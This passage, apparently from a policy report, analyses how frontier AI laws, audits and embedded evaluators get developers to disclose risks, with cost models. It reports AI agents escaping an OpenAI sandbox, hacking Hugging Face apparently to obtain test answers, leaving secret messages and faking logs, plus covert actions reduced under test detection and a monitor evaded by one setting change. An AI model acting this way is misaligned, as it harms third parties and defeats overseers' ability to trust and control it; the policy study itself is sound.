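The bill would also allow much larger fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that hid a bad result for 100 days could owe $100 million. In the earlier example, where disclosure cost $20 million, disclosing would become cheaper than hiding the result at about a 17% chance of exposure, compared with 95% in California. A daily fine also gives a company that has missed a deadline a reason to disclose soon.

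Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which would give the developer a strong reason to produce evidence that it had met them. But the government would need a written finding to issue a final order, which would last 90 days, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at any hearing. Until the government acts, a developer with damaging evidence may prefer to keep it from officials. The bill tries to limit this by giving the outside assessors access to unredacted records and requiring them to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

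Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would put part of the informal clearance system under published rules and court review. An administration might still be able to use export controls for some other stated reason.

The bill's original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. The new version would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, so they could act on a worrying disclosure that falls short of an emergency.

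Politico reported that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, he hadn't signed on to Trahan's changes, and she hadn't released the full text. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

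## Incident reporting rules and the AI agent breaches of 2026

Developers can plan their frameworks and model reports in advance, but after an accident they have to decide quickly whether the law requires them to tell anybody. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test inside OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This was the first prominent test of California's incident reporting rule, and a state official concluded that the rule didn't apply.

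### What developers have to report

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

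- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

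Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so the catastrophe clause's threshold is very high. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the weights clause wouldn't require the developer to report the theft.

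A press release from the office of California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made the reporting duty sound broader than it is. It listed "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, but did not mention that the duty generally applies only if someone is hurt.

The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to.

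Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours.

The EU also defines incidents by the harm they cause. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the most capable models to track such incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach,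 including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Signatories must also explain the chain of events and its root cause, and the Commission has issued a template for these reports.

The FRONTIER bill in Congress copies much of California's definition of an incident but removes the words about death and injury from the clauses on model weights and loss of control. The House text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days.

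| Rule | Deadline | Does someone have to suffer harm first? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Same definition as California |
| EU, AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes under the Act, though the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| FRONTIER bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not for stolen weights, loss of control or some deception |

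### Why the July breach didn't qualify

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, also quotes the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

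Three of the four clauses don't apply because they require death, injury or catastrophe, and the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The statute also excludes some evaluations, but only in the deception clause, and only if they were designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Some press accounts nevertheless cited the exclusion as a reason the breach wasn't covered. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

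In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they had done. Two weeks after the hearing, the AI research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deception than breaking out of a sandbox does.

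The hardest requirement to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

California's attorney general could reasonably argue against Snow's answer, because the clause requires only a greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents in July did both, which arguably showed that a much worse attack was more likely than people had thought. Snow's answer was probably right on the evidence available on 10 August, but the faked logs make it less certain.

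This sequence also shows a flaw in the rule's design. A developer must determine whether its model deceived it, and how much that increases the risk of a catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report anything. The 15 days start only when it discovers a qualifying incident. A developer that fixes the sandbox without studying the logs may never discover one, so the rule gives developers a legal reason not to look closely. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it before filing one.

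The FRONTIER bill would probably have covered the breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, interprets "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its sandbox, but its author isn't a lawyer and the bill doesn't define the phrase. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. It also notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

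In Europe, the breach might have fallen under the Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches. But one of the models involved was unreleased, so the AI Act may not have covered it. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

### Who brought the facts out

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help from OpenAI. It announced the breach on 16 July, saying that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't know whose. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed that the agent was its own.

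OpenAI could have kept quiet, but Hugging Face had already published an account and begun looking for the source, and OpenAI's reputation would have suffered badly if somebody else had traced the attack. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public did.

Outside investigators revealed the faked logs, but only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine just 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. Members of Congress had demanded key records with little success.

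Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April. SB 53 didn't require this disclosure either. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists were already asking how often such breaches happened at companies that hadn't disclosed them. Concern for its reputation is a likely explanation, although Anthropic may also have wanted to warn others.

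In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another case, a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found out in August, but the Australian government had to wait until 10 September for the company to tell it. That was 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out and about three months after the access. The 15-day limit in California's SB 53 wouldn't have helped much even if it had applied, because the report would have gone to California's government, and the law doesn't require developers to notify organizations their models break into. Data-breach laws usually put duties on the hacked organization, which is little use if that organization hasn't noticed the breach.

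As far as the public record shows, these facts came out because the victim, the press or the developers chose to disclose them, not because any AI incident law required it. That record is necessarily incomplete, since companies may have filed confidential reports. It also excludes any breaches that the victim missed and the developer kept to itself, where a legal duty to report would matter most.

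### Would SB 53's fine make a developer report?

Suppose the law had clearly covered the July breach and exposure would cost the developer $20 million, as in the earlier example of a bad test result. With SB 53's $1 million fine, reporting is again cheaper only if the chance of exposure is more than 20/21, or about 95%.

That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Each row after the first changes one of them.

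| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost if silence fails | Chance of exposure that makes reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum fine | $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
| The law doesn't cover the incident | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| Concealment costs a further $20 million in lost trust | $20 million | $41 million | 49% |
| The report stays confidential and costs $5 million | $5 million | $21 million | 24% |
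| The FRONTIER bill's daily fine, 30 days after the deadline | $20 million | $50 million | 40% |

Confidentiality makes the biggest difference here. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A developer that trusts the state to keep its report private risks much less by filing than by publishing a blog post. If the developer expects a leak, the threshold moves back towards 95%.

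The extra loss from concealment is probably large for a company that markets itself as careful, because customers would reasonably wonder what else it had hidden.

Employees also raise the chance of exposure. If 100 employees know about an incident, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A 63% chance of exposure wouldn't be enough to make the company report if the $1 million fine were the only added cost of concealment. It would be enough if concealment also cost the company $20 million in lost trust.

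SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation, but its narrow definition of an incident weakens the protection. A covered employee can safely report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the law doesn't require the company to report an incident, failing to report it isn't a violation, so the employee has to rely on the second ground. The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts of model weights that damage property, but this definition helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't add to what the company must report.

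For companies that obey reporting laws out of habit, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the fine, because a careful lawyer may read SB 53 and correctly conclude that the company has nothing to file.

### Attempts to change the rule

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This was a marked change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that came before SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that it had opposed SB 53 too.

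The proposal would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and it addresses a real weakness, since developers can't report what they haven't noticed. But under the passage Engadget quotes, developers would have to monitor for attacks and strengthen security, without having to tell the state what they find. The proposal's definition would also exclude stolen weights and escapes that didn't touch anyone else's data.

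Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting rules that would cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show that safeguards have failed, even if no one is harmed. A developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a fuller account later. Arnold and Llerena would also give officials power to investigate, because a date and a short statement wouldn't be enough to establish details such as how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the company took to notice.

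Wiener says SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July breach. The bill would have required developers to report each AI safety incident to the attorney general. Wiener may be right, since the bill didn't make injury a condition. But it did require that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

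Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not to the definition of an incident. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, but the law doesn't give it power to widen California's definition of an incident. Widening it would require a vote in the legislature, whose session ended nine days after OpenAI made its request.

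No amendment to the incident clauses appears to have followed by early December. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, still said California needed, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

Some federal proposals would repeat California's difficulty. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill counts only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not apply to the breach that prompted it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative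 Nathaniel Moran had introduced in June, looks better suited to such cases. PYMNTS reports that it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but no penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed so far. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first anonymized summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027. A low count in that summary could mean that developers left incidents unreported or that the law didn't cover the failures they had.

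## Checking disclosures and putting them to use

A developer can file every report the law requires and still leave officials unable to tell whether its claims are true. Contract theorists mostly avoid this problem by assuming that a court can verify what the parties told each other. In the shipping example, the carrier didn't need to check a shipper's claim to have 1,000 at stake, because the claim raised the price she had to pay. A developer that claims its model is safe can instead gain a quicker launch or less scrutiny, so the regulator has to check the claim.

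### When a regulator can verify a capability claim

Proving that a model can do something is much easier than proving that it can't. If a developer says its model can find a certain kind of software flaw, an official can ask for a demonstration. If the developer says the model can't help anyone make a pathogen, its evidence is a record of failed attempts, and a more skilled tester might have succeeded.

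Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A developer that makes 50 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no successes, and can then truthfully report a score of zero. An official who makes another 50 attempts has the same chance of getting zero and confirming the result. Reducing the chance of missing the danger to 5% would take about 300 attempts.

Testers also choose the tools and software around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". A model that fails a task when it can only answer questions may complete it when it can run code, keep notes and try again. OpenAI therefore wants evaluation reports to state which claim the setup was meant to support.

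A court or regulator can check a narrow claim, such as that one version of a model, using certain tools, completed none of 40 tasks in 50 attempts at each. To do so, it needs the logs and access to the same version. But a list of failed attempts can't settle whether an attacker could do harm with the model, which is what the public wants to know.

Developers also decide which version of a model outsiders test, and when. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but the breach did involve an unreleased model.

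A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the share of tests in which it took them fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models they studied often detected that they were being tested, and were less likely to act covertly in those cases. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal this, because the model could detect them again.

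### Documents, audits, government tests and embedded evaluators

The easiest check is to have an expert read the developer's report and ask questions about it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages missing from the public version. They also had a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find weak arguments this way, but the developer supplies nearly all the evidence.

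An auditor can also inspect records, as will happen in Illinois's annual audits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes between auditing whether a developer follows its safety framework and auditing whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audits mainly address compliance, so a developer that promised very little could pass.

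The developer also chooses and pays the Illinois auditor, who may go easy on a client to keep the work. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. That could help exclude bad auditors, but companies would still pay their own auditors. ARI would eventually have two accredited private examiners check each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A lenient examiner would then risk being contradicted by a stricter one.

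Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. ARI wants the government to do all the examining at first, partly because it thinks there isn't a healthy market in private examiners yet.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the inspectors who visit banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's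 infrastructure, so a document review would probably have missed it.

| Form of checking | What the checker can see | Independence from the developer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The report, some unpublished passages and answers to questions | Limited, because the developer supplies the evidence | Low |
| Annual audit in Illinois | Records of whether the developer complied with the law | Limited, because the developer hires the auditor | Moderate |
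| Government testing | The model, and any records the law lets officials demand | Strong, if officials have legal access | High, and mostly public |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and staff | Varies, because the developer currently sets the terms | High for both sides |

### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

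Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

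METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see what METR concluded and know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge the reasoning for themselves. This is still better than relying on Anthropic alone, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

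Anthropic's other named embedded evaluator, Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

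OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

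Critics replied that this was much less than an employee's access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

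*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers then at least know that Apollo asked, which makes OpenAI's silence easier to interpret than that of a firm that may have nothing to disclose.

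The arrangement still depends on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

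Leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It also encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary, so ignoring this clause breaks no law. CNBC notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI has presented its assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, so the clause may have given OpenAI a promise that is easier to keep.

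Voluntary assessments also carry a legal risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may create similar evidence against itself, a risk it avoids by refusing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let developers withdraw before evaluators publish. Developers would then be less afraid to host assessments, but they could also withdraw to hide bad findings unless the public knew that the assessment had begun.

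### Why firms might hide good news

A developer may also want to hide that strong safeguards are cheap, because a regulator that learns this may require them and take away the developer's choice. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Ambec and Coria (2021), in *The informational value of environmental taxes*, model it for a plant that pays a pollution tax and must also meet a standard that the regulator can revise.

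Suppose the regulator requires the plant to cut its emissions by only 6 tonnes a year because it believes cuts are expensive. They are actually cheap for this plant, and each tonne it cuts saves it 10 in tax.

| Emissions cut (tonnes) | Cost of the cuts | Tax saved | Plant's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 60 | 42 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 12 | 72 | 120 | 48 |
| 16 | 128 | 160 | 32 |

The plant does best in a single year by cutting 10 tonnes, but that reveals its low costs. If each tonne cut is worth 16 to the public, a regulator that knows those costs will require 16 tonnes from then on. The plant would gain 8 this year and lose 10 every year afterwards, so it cuts only 6 tonnes to hide its low costs.

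The regulator could do better by promising not to use everything it learns. If it committed to requiring only 12 tonnes, the plant would gain 50 this year and 48 in later years, compared with 42 for hiding. The plant would therefore reveal its costs, and the public would get twice the original cut. Ambec and Coria also find that a higher tax makes firms more likely to reveal low costs, because hiding then means paying more tax.

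Ambec and Coria tested part of the model on Swedish boilers that emit nitrogen oxides. Sweden introduced a national tax on these emissions in 1992, but only for larger boilers. Local authorities and courts set separate standards for individual boilers. They compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 untaxed ones, using standards from 1980 to 2012. If regulators learn from how firms respond to the tax, the standards for taxed boilers should change more often and tighten more than those for untaxed boilers.

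They did revise the standards for taxed boilers more often, changing 60% of them compared with 41% for other boilers. The evidence that the revisions were stricter is weaker. Across all revisions, the tax made no clear difference to strictness, but the first revision of a taxed boiler's standard was about 40% stricter than that of an untaxed one. Among taxed boilers, those that had beaten their standards by more than the median also had them revised more often, but the revisions were clearly stricter only for boilers already running when the tax began.

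The study provides some evidence that regulators tighten the rules after firms do well, which would give firms a reason to hide good performance. It doesn't measure whether any firm did this.

ARI's proposal would create a similar incentive for AI developers. A developer that demonstrated stronger safety measures could prompt the government to require more in the next round, and the required level of safety could never fall. But the new requirement would apply to every covered developer, whereas the Swedish standards applied to one boiler at a time, so a developer with unusually cheap safeguards might welcome a rule that cost its rivals more. A developer would probably be most reluctant to disclose stronger measures when the resulting requirement would be expensive for it to meet.

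### Whether anyone can read the reports and act on them

A regulator needs people who understand the reports, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies each receive the information in their own fields. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for and responds to disasters.

ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't continuously examine every developer and type of risk. ARI would have the government hire examiners with the special pay that national laboratories can offer, and create a permanent team like the one that supervises the largest American banks. Even if private examiners took over much of the work, the government would still do some so that its staff could recognize when a private examiner had done a bad job.

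Since only a few companies train frontier models, officials can probably read all of their frameworks and summaries. The evidence behind those documents is harder to review. An official who spends five minutes on each record of what an AI agent did would need more than four years of full-time work to read 100,000 of them. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take about two weeks, but if one record in 1,000 shows something dangerous, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous records.

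Even specialists have struggled with the volume. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. A regulator that demanded every log would have the same difficulty. Summaries would be easy to read, but a regulator that accepted only these would need a way to request the underlying records when something looked wrong.

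Officials also need the power to act on what they learn. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. That body would then need its own legal authority. A developer that truthfully tells California about a serious danger has complied with SB 53's reporting duty, and SB 53 doesn't let officials stop the release.

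California instead sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI disclosed only six in September, but the figure of 80 is an allegation, and the state may count incidents more broadly than the company does.

### Public and confidential disclosure

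Public reports let outsiders check a developer's claims but give the developer more reason to withhold details, as the contrast between California's and Europe's rules showed. They also let voters see whether the regulator is doing its job, since an agency that ignores a confidential warning may never have to explain itself.

The hardest cases involve information that is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. The METR report on Anthropic is an example, because the best evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research may also show rivals how to speed up theirs. Kolt and colleagues propose giving training details only to governments, but sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They concede that the categories overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions safely may also make the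 model more useful.

ARI would instead have developers publish their safety frameworks and test results for released models, and file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research. The government would publish an annual summary combining the companies' figures. With so few companies, the summary would have to be vague to keep each one's figures secret.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts are fairly lenient about requirements to state uncontroversial facts about a product, but much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The state argued that it only wanted transparency,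 but the court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions.

The same court ruled in another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, that California probably couldn't make online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. It may matter more for AI, because frontier AI laws also require risk assessments. A state could reply that whether a model helps people make weapons is a technical question about a product, and much less political than the question of what counts as hate speech.

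AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training data, claiming that it compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In early 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law but did not make a final ruling on either claim.

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts, such as which tests a developer ran, how many attempts it made and what happened. Those facts are also easier to verify than an opinion about catastrophic risk. But a regulator with few experts may need the developer's opinion to understand the results.

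## Rules that make candour the cheaper choice for AI developers

The frontier AI laws require the same kinds of document from every developer and leave officials to work out which ones to believe. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer blamed much of the difficulty of regulating AI on the information gap between regulators and firms. He proposed offering firms a choice of rules, designed so that safe and risky firms choose differently.

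According to a summary on the personal website aritang, firms would choose between two tracks. The first offers lighter rules to a firm that gives a certified auditor full access. A firm on the second gives no access but faces strict liability, with penalties that match the cost to society of the harm it causes.

Fryer argues that uniform mandates, such as New York's RAISE Act, generate paperwork without revealing which firms are risky. Careful and careless developers can both file a framework and a model report, so the filings don't distinguish them. He also argues that badly designed rules backfire, and says he is working with companies that gave up good hiring algorithms because of the legal risk. But those companies were worried about discrimination claims, so their experience is weak evidence about disclosure by frontier developers.

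The criticism is partly right, but uniform duties still create records. If a developer falsely states in writing that it ran a test, officials can punish the false statement, which they couldn't do if the developer had said nothing. The Toxics Release Inventory also showed that a uniform duty can turn up facts that a firm's managers didn't know. A legislature could adopt Fryer's tracks and still require incident reports from every developer.

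### Working through the two tracks

Suppose the audit track costs a firm 5 in fees and staff time, plus a penalty of 100 if the auditor finds a serious fault. The auditor has a 1% chance of finding one at a safe firm and a 30% chance at a risky one, so the audit track costs the safe firm 6 on average and the risky firm 35. On the liability track, a firm that causes an accident pays for the harm, which is 2,500. The chance of an accident is 0.4% for the safe firm and 1% for the risky one, so the safe firm expects to pay 10 and the risky firm 25.

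| Firm | Average cost of audit track | Average cost of liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 10 | Audit |
| Risky | 35 | 25 | Liability |
| Safe, with assets of 500 | 6 | 2 | Liability |
| Risky, with assets of 500 | 35 | 5 | Liability |
| Equally likely to be safe or risky | 20.5 | 17.5 | Liability |

If both firms can pay in full and know their own risk, they make different choices, and the regulator learns which firm is risky without inspecting either. This works only if the penalty is between about 67 and 500. Below that range, the risky firm would also choose the audit, and above it the safe firm would avoid the audit.

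The auditor must also be good at finding faults. If the risky firm could hide enough to cut its chance of being caught from 30% to below 20%, it would choose the audit track too. So Fryer's design still depends on the audit methods that regulators now find difficult.

A more serious objection is that the risky firm can keep its secrets, so the regulator learns that the firm is dangerous but not what is wrong with its model. This may be acceptable if the firm can compensate anyone it hurts, because strict liability then gives it good reason to fix the fault. It is much less acceptable if the fault could help someone start an epidemic.

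### Firms that can't pay and firms that don't know

The table's third and fourth rows show what happens when firms are judgment-proof. A firm with assets of 500 can pay only a fifth of the 2,500 in damages, so the liability track costs the safe firm 2 and the risky firm 5. Both choose it, so the regulator learns nothing from the choice. The public bears the other four-fifths of any harm.

Lawmakers could reserve the liability track for firms with enough money or insurance. In the example, the safe firm returns to the audit track if it must be able to pay more than 1,500. But a frontier model might do more harm than any developer could pay for, and insurers might not want to cover it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that in the 1980s American makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggled to afford or even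 find liability insurance, because nobody could predict what courts would award. If insurers refused to cover AI developers, this requirement would effectively close the liability track, and Fryer's choice would become a mandatory audit.

A firm that doesn't know whether it is safe or risky chooses liability if it puts the chance of being risky above about 29%, and the regulator may then wrongly conclude that it is hiding something. If the firm thinks the two are equally likely, learning its type before choosing would cut its average cost from 17.5 to 15.5, so it would pay up to 2 for a test. But a thorough evaluation of a frontier model might cost far more than the firm would save, and the firm would then stay ignorant.

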